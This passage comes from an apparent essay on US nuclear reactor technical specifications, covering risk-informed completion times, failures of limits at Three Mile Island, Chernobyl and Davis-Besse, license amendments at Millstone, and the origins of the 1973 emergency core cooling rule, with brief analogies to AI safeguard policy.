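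Only about half of the shutdowns that crews began under the rule ended with the reactor off. Mann takes this as evidence that more time would avoid more shutdowns, which is plausible. But the figure also means that crews often solve the problem within the present deadline. Owners also have a commercial motive to avoid shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is off.

The early drafts did not persuade the NRC's staff. At a meeting in November 2024, they told the task force that it would have to revise the proposal to include a regulatory and safety justification. By then the discussion was about a delay of 6 hours instead of 24.

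### Safety limits and late tests

Operators must shut down the reactor within one hour of exceeding a safety limit, compared with seven hours under the default rule. If the reactor is already off when the pressure limit is exceeded, the template requires them to bring the pressure down within five minutes, because the vessel's steel may be cooler, which makes it less ductile and more likely to crack.

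The rules are much more lenient about late tests. A crew can extend most test intervals by a quarter, so a test due every 31 days is on time until 38.75 days have passed. This gives owners some flexibility in scheduling, but the extension does not apply to tests that the template requires only once.

If the owner discovers that a test is later than that, the crew can take another 24 hours or one more full interval, whichever is longer, to do the test before declaring the LCO unmet. For the 31-day test, the time between tests could therefore approach 70 days. The owner can use this delay only with a reasonable expectation that the equipment will pass, and must evaluate the risk if the delay exceeds 24 hours. If the equipment fails the test or the delay runs out, the LCO is unmet immediately.

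This leniency makes sense for equipment with a long record of passing, because a missed test is then weak evidence of a fault. It would be harder to justify for a new AI safeguard, since a developer would have few past results to suggest that the safeguard would have passed.

### When owners may break the rules

The specifications are based on a defined list of accidents, and a real emergency may not be on it. Federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) therefore lets a crew depart from the license in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety and sees no way to provide adequate or equivalent protection within the license. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and the owner must report it to the NRC within an hour.

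The other route, enforcement discretion, is for situations where following the license would force an unnecessary shutdown. The NRC has long regarded full power and cold shutdown as the two safest states for a reactor, with more risk in moving between them, according to the guidance that Mann quotes. An owner can ask the agency to hold off enforcement for a set period. According to older NRC guidance, the owner still violates the license during that period, but the agency chooses not to enforce it.

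According to the NRC's Enforcement Manual, the policy covers operating commercial reactors but not reactors in certain extended shutdowns under special oversight. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules* reports that the policy was still in use in 2026, when the agency sought to renew the paperwork for requests. An owner must explain why the request is safe and evaluate the possible consequences. Mann doubts that anyone could obtain this relief within the one hour LCO 3.0.3 allows, which is another reason the task force wants more time.

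Neither route changes the limit. Someone has to take responsibility for each departure and give reasons that the regulator can examine.

### Calculating a completion time

The fixed times depend little on what else is wrong at the plant. A crew normally has 72 hours to repair a diesel generator, whether everything else works or several unrelated machines are also out of service. In 2007 the NRC accepted a method for calculating a time based on the plant's actual condition, and plants with permission to use it can apply that time instead of the fixed one in many of their LCOs.

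The method begins with the fixed time, which engineers call the front stop. If a repair will take longer, the owner can use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to calculate an extension. The total cannot exceed 30 days, a limit called the backstop.

The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, from 2018, sets out the limits. While the equipment is out of service, the added probability of damage to the reactor core must stay within 1 in 100,000. This probability is the added frequency of core damage multiplied by the time:

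added frequency per year × time in years ≤ 0.00001

time in days = 365 × 0.00001 ÷ added frequency per year

If a broken component raises the frequency of core damage by 1 in 1,000 a year, the owner has 3.65 days. If it adds 1 in 10,000 a year, the formula gives 36.5 days, but the owner gets 30 because the time is capped. The cap applies whenever the added frequency is below about 1.2 in 10,000 a year.

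A second limit covers large early releases, which are radioactive releases big enough and soon enough to harm people before they can evacuate. The added probability of such a release must not exceed 1 in 1,000,000, and the owner must use whichever limit gives the shorter time.

An invented and very simplified example shows where the added frequency comes from. Suppose a plant loses the grid three times in a century, each of its two diesel generators has a 5% chance of failing when needed, and there is a 10% chance that the crew cannot restore power before the core is damaged. With both generators available, the frequency of core damage from this cause is:

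0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0000075 per year

With one generator already broken, only the other has to fail:

0.03 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00015 per year

The difference is about 1.4 in 10,000 a year, which gives the owner 25.6 days. A real PRA involves the same kind of arithmetic for thousands of combinations of equipment failures, human errors, fires and floods.

The allowed time depends heavily on whether the two generators could share a fault. If whatever broke the first, such as contaminated fuel, raised the second's chance of failure from 5% to 15%, the allowed time would drop to about 8 days. If the fixed time runs out before the owner has finished looking for a shared cause, the owner must either include that possibility in the calculation or take extra precautions to protect the remaining equipment.

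Some plants lack a PRA for certain hazards, such as earthquakes. Their owners can instead add a deliberately high estimate of the risk from those hazards. In the invented example, adding 5 in 100,000 a year for earthquakes would shorten the original 25.6 days to 19.

The owner has to recalculate the allowed time when the plant's condition changes. For planned work, it must do so beforehand. After an unexpected failure, it must do so within 12 hours or the fixed completion time, whichever is shorter. It does not have to recalculate if the change would lengthen the allowed time.

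Suppose ten days into the original 25.6 days, a second component fails and raises the total added frequency to 1 in 1,000 a year. The plant has already used about 39% of its allowance of 1 in 100,000. At the new rate, the rest would last a little over two days.

Several further rules limit the method. Owners may not voluntarily enter a condition in which the total frequency of core damage exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year. Once they expect to use more than a tenth of the allowance, they must take precautions, such as postponing other risky work. At least every 24 months, they must add up the risk from all their extensions and check that it averages less than 1 in 100,000 a year.

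Most importantly, owners cannot use the method when a system can no longer do its job. An owner may calculate an extension if one of two trains is broken, but if both are broken, the fixed time applies, however small the calculated risk. LCO 3.8.1 therefore does not allow a calculated extension when both diesel generators are lost. It does allow one when both grid circuits are lost, because the accident analysis relies on the generators when the grid fails.

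The NRC arrived at this restriction after suspending its 2012 approval of an earlier version. It suspended the approval in *Issues with Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-505, Revision 1* (2016), a letter to the owners' task force, after finding problems in the first applications. Most of the concerns were about conditions in which every train of a required system was out of service.

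With this method, the license contains a risk limit and a procedure for converting it into hours, instead of the number of hours itself. The owner does the calculation. The resulting time reflects the state of the plant more closely than the judgments of 1974 did, but only if the PRA is right.

### Davis-Besse's application

On July 1, 2026, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio applied to use calculated completion times. It asked the NRC to approve the change within 12 months of accepting the application for review (Craven, 2026, *License Amendment Request to Revise Technical Specifications*).

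The plant would calculate extensions only when the reactor is running or starting up. The owner excluded conditions where it could not verify that the safety function would survive, or where the PRA neither models the function adequately nor contains a suitable substitute. If a condition might include a complete loss of function, a note in the specifications would rule out an extension.

The probabilistic risk assessment has to match the plant as built and operated, and outside experts have to review it. The application includes the results of those reviews, the plant's baseline frequencies of core damage and large early release, and reasons for leaving out any source of risk that the models do not cover. The NRC's method requires the total frequency of core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year and that of large early releases below 1 in 100,000 a year, so a plant whose baseline was already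 close to those limits would have little room for extensions. The owner would also have to report newly developed calculation methods to the NRC.

Craven argues that the program would better account for several components being out of service at once than the present specifications do. This is probably the best argument for it, since fixed times mostly deal with one LCO at a time.

The application also states that an accident would have the same consequences during an extended outage as during one of the length already allowed. That is true if the remaining equipment works, but a longer outage gives an accident more time to occur while the plant has no spare. In its evaluation, the NRC accepts that a system is less likely to succeed without its spare, and relies on the calculated limits to keep the added risk small.

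### How far to trust the calculation

An error in the PRA causes an error in the deadline. If the PRA estimates the added frequency at a third of its true value, the formula allows three times as much time as it should, up to the 30-day cap.

According to the NRC's evaluation, most uncertainties make little difference because they affect the results with and without the broken equipment in similar ways. That is true of an omitted hazard that adds the same amount to both results, since the amount cancels when the owner subtracts one from the other, but an error that multiplies both results also multiplies the difference. In the invented example, if the plant really lost the grid six times in a century instead of three, both frequencies and the difference between them would double, and the correct time would be 12.8 days instead of 25.6.

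A risk calculation can depend heavily on one assumption. One owner wanted to run its reactor for 62 days while it repaired a broken diesel generator, more than twice as long as the calculated method would ever allow. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* recounts how an NRC panel, reviewing a staff member's dissent, examined the owner's risk assessment. The assessment gave the emergency equipment a small chance of failing in an accident when the generator was working, but assumed that all the equipment would work perfectly during the 62 days without it. The panel found this unrealistic and not conservative. In the invented example, the same assumption would reduce the remaining generator's chance of failure from 5% to zero. The calculated risk of running with one generator would then be zero, and the formula would set no time limit.

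In *Assessing the Impact of TSTF 505 Initiative 4b Risk-Informed Completion Times*, NRC analyst Zoulis tested what might happen if owners made heavy use of extensions. Zoulis took the agency's risk models for nine reactors and increased the share of the year that equipment was out for testing and maintenance. Doubling that share raised the estimated frequency of core damage by 12% to 49%, and multiplying it by five raised the frequency by 49% to 291%.

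In the most extreme case, every modeled component was out of service for 30 days a year, and the frequency rose to between about 4 and 11 times its normal value. Zoulis stresses that no owner could or would run a plant like this. One reactor reached 1.08 in 10,000 a year, just over the NRC's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and every reactor's increase was larger than the NRC's guideline of 1 in 100,000 a year. These figures do not quite support Zoulis's conclusion that the results stay below the NRC's thresholds even in this case.

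Part of the excess came from the software. For the two reactors with the largest increases, the model had included combinations that the specifications forbid, such as taking pumps from both trains of a system out for maintenance at once. Zoulis found the mistake by looking into results that seemed too high, so a mistake that made the risk look too low might not have attracted the same attention.

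Owners can check parts of a PRA against experience, such as how often their pumps fail to start and how often the grid goes down. They cannot check the final figure this way, because a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year would almost certainly close before it had an accident. The model also covers only the failures its builders thought to include. At Davis-Besse in 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten a cavity through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, down to its thin inner lining.

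## When have reactor limits failed, and who may change them?

At Davis-Besse, acid corroded the reactor vessel head while the plant's measured leakage stayed under the numerical limit in its license. The crew obeyed the limit, but doing so did not reveal the damage. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew ran the reactor in a state that the specifications forbade. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators broke a limit on a quantity whose current value they could not see, and nobody had properly explained the limit's purpose to them.

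### Three Mile Island: two closed valves

Early on March 28, 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The emergency feedwater pumps started, but closed valves on both supply lines blocked their water from reaching the steam generators. The specifications did not allow the reactor to run with both lines shut. Workers had probably left the valves closed after testing the pumps two days earlier.

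The control room had a light for each valve to show that it was closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and the operators overlooked the other. They opened the valves about eight minutes into the accident.

The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that those eight minutes added to the operators' confusion but did not significantly change the outcome. A relief valve on the pressurizer did much more harm when it stuck open for over two hours. The operators misjudged how much water was left in the system and cut back the emergency cooling.

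The limit on emergency feedwater was good, and a person standing next to the valves could have checked whether the plant was meeting it. It failed because a test of whether the pumps worked apparently left the plant unable to use them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by switching off a misuse filter for an evaluation and forgetting to switch it back on.

### Chernobyl: a limit the operators could not see

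Chernobyl's Unit 4 reactor had a large graphite core cooled by boiling water. In some conditions, extra steam in the core sped up the chain reaction, which produced more heat and therefore more steam. The operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods, most of which they lowered into the core from above.

One limit concerned the "operating reactivity margin", which is roughly the absorbing power of the control rods in the core, counted in standard rods. The operating procedures called for a margin of at least 26 to 30 rods at full power. The crew needed the chief engineer's permission to run with fewer than 26, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately.

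The values in the table come from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The crew was reducing power for a test of whether a turbine could keep some pumps running as it slowed down after losing its steam.

| Time | Margin (rods) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| April 25, 01:06 | 31 | The crew begins to reduce power |
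| April 25, 07:10 | 13.2 | Below the limit, but the reactor keeps running |
| April 25, 15:20 | 16.8 | The test is on hold at the request of the grid controller in Kiev |
| April 25, 23:10 | 26 | The crew resumes the power reduction |
| April 26, 01:22:30 | 8 | About a minute before an operator presses the shutdown button |

Nobody in the control room knew the last figure, which specialists at another plant calculated from a magnetic tape after the accident. The control room had no gauge for the margin, so an operator had to estimate it from the rod positions or ask for a computer calculation. The computer was about 50 meters from the control console, took readings from some 4,000 points, and needed 10 to 15 minutes to produce a value.

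The crew did have the figure of 13.2 on the previous morning, but they had reason to doubt it because, according to the operating log, the program had left out 12 automatic control rods. The procedures did not say what to do when the calculation was unreliable. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, nevertheless assumed that the crew had broken the rule deliberately. It also found that this earlier violation, which lasted more than six hours, did not cause the accident.

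The operators thought the limit existed to help them keep the power even across the core. They did not know that the shutdown system also depended on it. Most rods had a section of graphite hanging below the absorber, and when a rod was fully withdrawn there was water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

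Calculations after the accident showed that the shutdown system's effect depended on the margin. With about 30 rods' worth, the system strongly suppressed the reaction. With about 15, it had only a weak effect during the first six seconds, and with 7, it accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds. The procedures required a shutdown when the margin was too low, but by the time of the test, shutting down had become dangerous.

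An operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, for reasons the Soviet commission could not establish. Three seconds later, power had risen from about 200 megawatts to more than 530. The IAEA's group was not certain what started the surge but thought the control rods were probably a decisive factor.

The designers had known about the problem since 1983, when tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 revealed it. The chief design organization wrote to the plants that it planned to bar crews from fully withdrawing more than 150 rods, but it never imposed the restriction.

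Even a crew that kept the margin above 15 could have been in danger, because the margin did not show where the rods were. Rods just outside the core could not slow the reaction quickly, whatever the calculated margin. The operating procedures also set the minimum at 15, while a design document set it at 10. After the accident, the Soviet authorities raised the shutdown limit to 30, put a numerical display in the control room and had the rods redesigned.

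Another limit, on continuous operation at low power, did not exist. In 1986, Soviet experts wrongly told the IAEA that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, and the agency's first report treated the low power of the test as a violation. The designers had no calculations or measurements of how steam affected the reaction below half power, so they had not recognized low power as dangerous. Limits derived from a safety analysis can leave out a hazard because nobody analyzed the conditions in which it appears.

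### Davis-Besse: obeying the wrong number

The water in a pressurized water reactor contains boric acid. When the water leaks out, it turns to steam and leaves behind the acid, which can corrode carbon steel. At Davis-Besse, water leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles that carry the control rod drive mechanisms through the vessel head. On March 5, 2002, during work on that nozzle, the owner discovered a cavity in the head. It covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining, which was not designed to do so, was holding in the coolant there.

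The specifications allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the measured rate was normally below 0.1. It reached 0.8 in the months after October 1998, mainly because the owner had altered the discharge pipes of the pressurizer's safety valves. After the owner reversed the change in May 1999, the rate stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 until the shutdown in February 2002.

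Measuring a leak in gallons per minute makes sense for tracking coolant loss, but it is a poor guide to how fast the boric acid in the coolant is corroding the steel. Tests had shown that the acid could remove about four inches of steel a year at leak rates too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly. At that speed, it would corrode through the reactor vessel head in about 20 months, less than the two years between refueling shutdowns.

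A second limit did address the relevant problem, leaks through the boundary that holds the coolant. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* explains that the discovery of any such leak would have put the plant in violation. This limit was as strict as possible, but it had no effect until someone found a leak.

There were many signs of a leak. Boric acid clogged the coolers that keep the containment air at a safe temperature, and workers had to clean them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, then 11 more times before the shutdown. Workers had been replacing the filters on a radiation monitor once a month, but now they sometimes had to replace them every day. From May 1999, the filters collected a reddish-brown dust. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide and thought it probably came from a very small steam leak.

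The limit may have made these signs easier to dismiss. When the NRC's task force asked regional staff why they had not seen the leakage as a serious safety issue, one reason they gave was that the rate was below the limit. They treated compliance as evidence that the plant was safe, although the limit could not support that conclusion. A developer whose model scores just below a dangerous-capability threshold could similarly discount worrying reports from users.

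The NRC and the industry had considered this kind of damage in 1993. They concluded that workers looking for acid deposits would find a leak before the steel had lost much strength. Neither checked whether plants were doing these inspections properly, and at Davis-Besse the deposits hid part of the head. The NRC also encouraged owners to consider detectors for leaks much smaller than one gallon a minute, but by 2002 no American owner of a pressurized water reactor had installed one for these nozzles.

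In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until it refueled in the spring. The agency began preparing an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002, with extra precautions. An NRC inspection team later called the damage an unacceptable loss of margin in one of the three barriers, which stricter compliance with the one-gallon limit would not have prevented.

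### How an owner changes a limit

An owner that wants to change a number in its specifications has to apply for a license amendment. The application contains the altered pages, the technical reasons for the change, and an argument that it involves "no significant hazards consideration". For this, the owner must show that the amendment would not:

- significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident that has already been evaluated;
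- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident;
- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

The owner also sends a copy to the state government. The NRC normally publishes a notice so people can comment or ask for a hearing, and its staff write their own safety evaluation. In the 2026 application from Davis-Besse, Craven answers all three questions in the owner's favor and includes revised Bases. The NRC receives the Bases only for information, because the owner can update them under its own control program.

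All three questions compare the proposed change with the existing safety analysis. The word "significant" leaves room for judgment, but a reviewer can check which accidents the analysis covers and the margin it documents. A regulator reviewing a higher capability threshold for an AI model would need a comparable analysis to ask the same questions.

### Warm water at Millstone

Unit 2 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut uses water from Long Island Sound to cool its safety equipment. In 2012, its license required the water to average no more than 75°F over 24 hours and never exceed 77°F, according to CT Mirror. An earlier version of the condition, in an NRC document, had only the 75°F limit. It required a temperature check every 24 hours, or every six hours once the water was above 70°F. If the water exceeded that limit, the crew had six hours to reach hot standby and another 30 to reach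 cold shutdown.

The contiguous United States had its hottest July on record that year, and the water in the Sound was averaging 1.7°F above normal. The owner, Dominion, asked for an emergency amendment. The NRC's *Millstone Power Station Unit 2* (2012) granted it on August 10. Dominion expected the water to pass the limit around 5 p.m. that day.

In an emergency of this kind, the NRC can issue an amendment without advance notice, public comment or a prior hearing if the amendment involves no significant hazards consideration. The owner must explain why it could not have applied earlier, and it cannot use the emergency process if it caused the emergency by delaying. The NRC accepted that the weather was beyond Dominion's control. Dominion could not control one hot summer, but the problem was not entirely unforeseeable, because the water had warmed by about 2.8°F since the unit opened in 1975,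 according to CT Mirror.

The amendment kept the limits of 75°F and 77°F but changed how the crew measured the water temperature. Previously, the crew had to use the highest valid reading. Now they could average several readings, normally three, when the water was well mixed. If the errors of three similar thermometers are independent, averaging divides the typical error by the square root of three, or about 1.7. The owner could therefore run the plant with water closer to 75°F and be just as confident that the true temperature was no higher than that. When the water might not be well mixed, the crew still had to use the highest reading and also allow for instrument error.

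This method let the crew wait until the average reached 74.9°F, but it gained them very little time. *Millstone Unit 2 UHS* (Ambrosini, 2012), an update from the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant, reports that the water passed 74.9°F at 21:30 on August 11. The crew began to shut down at 00:44, then stopped at about 65% power when the temperature fell again. At 08:30, the 24-hour average reached 74.94°F. This time the crew was committed to shutting down even if conditions improved, and the reactor was in hot standby at 13:46.

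The plant shut down because the water was 0.04°F above the 75°F limit. Four days later, Ambrosini noted in *UHS basis info* (2012) that the plant's accident analysis appeared to start from 77°F. The limit looked conservative, but before changing it someone would have to check, for example, whether heat exchangers with some plugged tubes would still provide enough cooling with warmer water.

The unit returned to full operation on August 25, when the water was about 72°F, according to The Day's *Millstone's Unit 2 back in operation* (2012). The local newspaper first reported that the shutdown lasted 12 days, and later 11. In 2013, Dominion applied to raise the limit to 80°F for both of its operating units. According to The Day's *Millstone 2 may now use warmer cooling water*, the NRC approved the increase for Unit 2 in April 2014, the first at any of the 13 American nuclear plants on marine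 water. Plants on rivers and lakes had received increases before.

The NRC allowed Unit 3 to raise its temperature limit that July. The Day's *NRC permits Millstone Unit 3 to increase temperature limit of L.I. Sound* (2014) gives the same shutdown times as the old condition for Unit 2, so the required response to exceeding the limit stayed as strict even though the limit became easier to meet.

The 2012 amendment, which reduced an allowance for measurement error, took less than a month to approve. The increase to 80°F took about 20 months from the shutdown. If Ambrosini was right about the 77°F starting point, the existing accident analysis could not justify the new limit for Unit 2, so Dominion needed new calculations. The higher limit is not necessarily less safe, because the old one may only have reflected how warm people expected the Sound to get.

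### The NRC's revisions of 2025 and 2026

In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency had nine months to propose changes and 18 months, until November 2026, to finish them. By March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 sets of rule changes, three of them complete.

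The most important proposal for existing reactors came on July 1, 2026. The NRC (2026) called it the most comprehensive update of reactor licensing in decades. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarizes 17 main provisions of the roughly 550-page proposal, which the NRC estimated could save itself and the industry up to $1.86 billion. None of these provisions directly concerns technical specifications. Judging by the summary, specifications would still contain safety limits, LCOs and surveillance requirements, and owners would still need an amendment to change them.

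But the proposal could affect the calculations behind the limits. Section 50.59 of the regulations lets owners make some changes to a plant without asking the NRC, as long as the changes do not alter the technical specifications. One test is whether a change causes more than a minimal increase in the risk or consequences of an accident. Under the proposal, owners could use numerical risk results to show that a change passes this test. They could also change some analysis methods without the NRC's review if they had an acceptable program for verifying and validating the methods and assessing their uncertainty.

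An owner might then recalculate the peak pressure in an accident with a new method and find more margin below the safety limit. The limit in the license would still be 2,735 psi, but the NRC might not have reviewed the calculation that shows the plant stays below it. With a strict validation program, owners could replace crude old calculations with better ones, but a weak program would let the calculations gradually become less reliable without any visible change to the license.

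Two other planned changes concern who checks the NRC's decisions. One would streamline contested hearings in licensing proceedings, and the other would rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who review safety questions for the Commission. The committee was still looking for a new member in July 2026.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the regulations had fallen behind new technology and the country's energy needs, and that the proposal removed rigid rules and unnecessary conservatism. The agency also cites decades of operating experience, and reactor designs that don't fit its existing rules well. Millstone's original temperature limit turned out to be stricter than necessary, which gives this view some support.

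*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) objects to the broader program, mainly over radiation standards and licensing. Guerra and Khlaaf wrote it in November 2025, before the July proposal. AI companies want electricity for data centers much sooner than the 10 to 20 years that nuclear development usually takes, and Guerra and Khlaaf think this demand is pressuring regulators to lower their standards.

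In particular, Guerra and Khlaaf defend the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk, and the requirement that owners keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable. They argue that governments are reconsidering both principles without well-tested replacements, while also making nuclear regulators less independent.

They also oppose using language models to write licensing documents. In their view, the people who prepare a safety case have to reason about the plant and compare approaches, and a generated document would not give them the understanding that comes from doing so. This objection also applies to technical specifications, because an owner that does not understand why a limit exists is less likely to notice when the limit no longer protects the plant.

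Neither side's general argument settles whether a particular limit is too strict. At Millstone, the owner could point to a specific temperature limit, and the NRC could examine the analysis supporting a higher one. The dispute over independence is harder to resolve case by case, because outside reviewers are most useful when the owner and the regulator have both missed something. INSAG-7 lists insufficient independent safety review among the problems behind Chernobyl.

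The NRC has also streamlined its own work before. After Three Mile Island, it set up an office to study operating experience over the long term. It closed the office in 1999 to improve efficiency and gave the work to other parts of the agency. Three years later, the NRC's Davis-Besse task force found that the agency generally did not look for trends in failures in its remaining reviews, and had never systematically assessed how the cuts had affected those reviews' effectiveness.

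## How were reactor limits set before the models were validated?

Since December 1968, reactor owners have had to derive their technical specifications from a safety analysis. At the time, nobody had tested whether the emergency cooling in a large reactor would work. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was approving large plants anyway. It relied on distance from towns, strong buildings and an agreed worst-case accident.

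### Distance and a strong building

The government put its first reactors far from population centers. Designers soon moved closer and enclosed the reactors in steel or concrete to make up for the lost distance, as Walker recounts in *Containing the Atom* (1992). Nobody could say how much distance a containment building could replace. AEC staff drafted distance requirements in 1959, but the industry and the agency's outside advisers thought them too rigid. The AEC settled for looser site criteria and published a sample calculation separately.

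That calculation assumed that the fuel had already released all its radioactive noble gases and half its iodine into the containment, and that the building leaked slowly. It did not predict how an accident would unfold. It gave the distance people had to be from the reactor to keep their dose below a set value. The results were the size of an exclusion area under the owner's control, the size of a surrounding zone with few enough residents to protect or evacuate, and the distance to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people.

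In December 1962, the utility Consolidated Edison applied to build the world's largest power reactor at Ravenswood, in Queens, New York. For a reactor of that size, the sample calculation gave distances of 1 mile, 16.5 miles and 21.5 miles. The proposed exclusion area measured 675 by 550 feet, and five million people were within five miles of it during the day. The company's chairman told a reporter that the plant could safely be built in Times Square. The company relied on a double containment seven feet thick, which it said would hold even if the whole core melted.

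Consolidated Edison never built the reactor. The AEC later kept reactors out of the densest urban areas, but it had no formal rule and never defined exactly which areas were too dense.

The Ravenswood application also named the worst accident its designers considered credible, a complete break of the largest coolant pipe. Agreeing on such an accident let engineers size the safety equipment without knowing how often pipes break.

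### When containment was no longer enough

By 1966 manufacturers had made reactors much larger without enlarging the containment buildings in proportion, so the containment might not hold. Just after shutdown, decaying fission products give off up to about 7% of the heat the core was producing, so a larger core has more heat to remove.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked what would happen if the core melted at two proposed plants, Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point 2 in New York. Molten fuel might burn through the vessel and then the concrete floor, or react with water and explode. Neither manufacturer had a sure way to stop this. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" below the vessel but did not count on it as a primary safeguard.

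The committee drafted a letter urging the AEC to seek designs that could survive a melted core. The commissioners worried about how the public and the industry would react, and persuaded the committee to hold the letter back while a task force studied the problem. In October 1967 the task force acknowledged that if the emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, no one could be certain that the containment would hold.

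Public safety now depended on the emergency cooling. The task force thought small laboratory experiments gave enough reason to rely on it, but the AEC's regulatory staff considered the test data inadequate. Better data were supposed to come from the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT) in Idaho, a small working reactor that researchers would deliberately drain. In 1963 the AEC hoped to have it ready by 1965, but management problems, changes of plan, stricter quality standards and tight budgets delayed it by years.

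The AEC was also shifting money to a new type of reactor, the fast breeder. Its annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The federal budget office had asked why this research should keep growing when the agency was already licensing reactors it had judged safe.

### The interim criteria of 1971

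In late 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long. A power reactor's core is 12 feet long. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. High steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break.

The model had only one coolant loop, while a commercial plant has two to four, so water in a real reactor would have had other paths to the core. The tests therefore did not show that real systems would fail. But the analysts' methods had not predicted the result, and one of the scientists involved admitted they could not quantify the margin of safety.

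Separately, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had found that fuel cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F, although manufacturers claimed it would not fail below 2,700°F. Brittle cladding can shatter, and if the core collapses, water cannot circulate through it properly. The fuel rods might also swell by more than 100% and block the channels between them. In the industry's experiments, they had swelled by at most 60%.

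The AEC tried to keep these results quiet until the *Washington Post* reported the Idaho tests in May 1971. In February it had adopted general design criteria, one of which required "abundant" emergency cooling. Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer on the advisory committee, had called an earlier draft of the criteria "pious platitudes". In June, the AEC replaced "abundant" with something an analyst could check. After a loss of coolant:

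- the cladding must not exceed 2,300°F;
- it must cool down before it becomes brittle;
- no more than 1% of it may react with water or steam;
- analysts must assume that emergency coolant injected while the system is still emptying never reaches the core.

The assumption about lost coolant came directly from the failed tests. Nobody knew how much water would bypass the core, so the AEC required analysts to assume the worst case for that stage of the accident. This removed a quarter to a third of the emergency supply from the calculation.

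The criteria effectively capped the heat a reactor could generate. The AEC expected two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida to lose 7% or 8% of their peak output, and Indian Point 2 to lose 2%.

Hanauer, by then an AEC adviser, was leading a staff review of emergency cooling, and the agency issued the criteria before he had finished. Walker concludes that the agency did so mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plant applications were under review, Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing, and the boards that ruled on licenses would soon meet and need reassurance.

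Some of Hanauer's own reviewers thought the computer programs were unproven. William Cottrell, Oak Ridge's head of nuclear safety research, passed on his staff's doubts that a limit of 2,300°F would prevent brittleness under all conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists called for a halt to new operating licenses. In December 1971, the board considering Indian Point 2's license said it did not have enough information to grant it.

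In a separate case, opponents asked the AEC to shut down or reduce the power of twenty plants, arguing that the interim criteria were inadequate. The agency refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

### The hearings and the final rule

The AEC held one hearing for all plants to avoid having the same argument at each one. Its sessions took up about six months between January 1972 and July 1973, and researchers from the agency's own laboratories testified that they had doubts about the computer models. The Commission announced the final rule, 10 CFR 50.46, in December 1973.

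The rule lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and limited oxidation to 17% of the cladding's original thickness at any point. Hydrogen from the reaction between metal and steam could not exceed 1% of the amount produced if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core had to keep a shape that water could cool, and the cooling had to continue for as long as necessary.

Temperature and oxidation need separate limits. The oxidation limit covers rods that can become brittle after a long time at a moderate temperature. But very hot cladding absorbs oxygen deeper into the metal and can become brittle with less oxide on its surface, so the rule also caps the temperature.

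The *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026) describes both limits as surrogates for whether the core can still be cooled. A surrogate can become unreliable when the equipment changes. American reactor owners now want to leave fuel in the reactor for longer, and in an accident, pellets that have been used for a long time may break into fragments that move within the rod or escape from it. Cladding temperature does not directly measure that danger.

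An appendix to the rule, Appendix K, prescribed how to calculate the accident. Among other things, analysts had to assume that:

- the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power;
- decay heat was 1.2 times the standard value of the day;
- the most damaging single failure had disabled some of the emergency equipment;
- once boiling crisis had occurred at some point on a rod, efficient boiling did not return there while the system was emptying, even if the calculated conditions would have allowed it.

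The effects add up. Suppose a reactor licensed for 3,000 megawatts of heat produces 210 megawatts of decay heat just after shutdown. With the required assumptions about power and decay, the analyst has to remove 22% more:

210 × 1.02 × 1.2 ≈ 257 megawatts

The margin in the limit on boiling crisis came from the measured scatter of many experiments. Nobody had comparable data for a whole reactor losing its coolant, so the AEC could not calculate a margin the same way. Instead, it required assumptions that should all make the calculated temperature too high, and compared the result with a limit based on tests of cladding.

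### What LOFT measured

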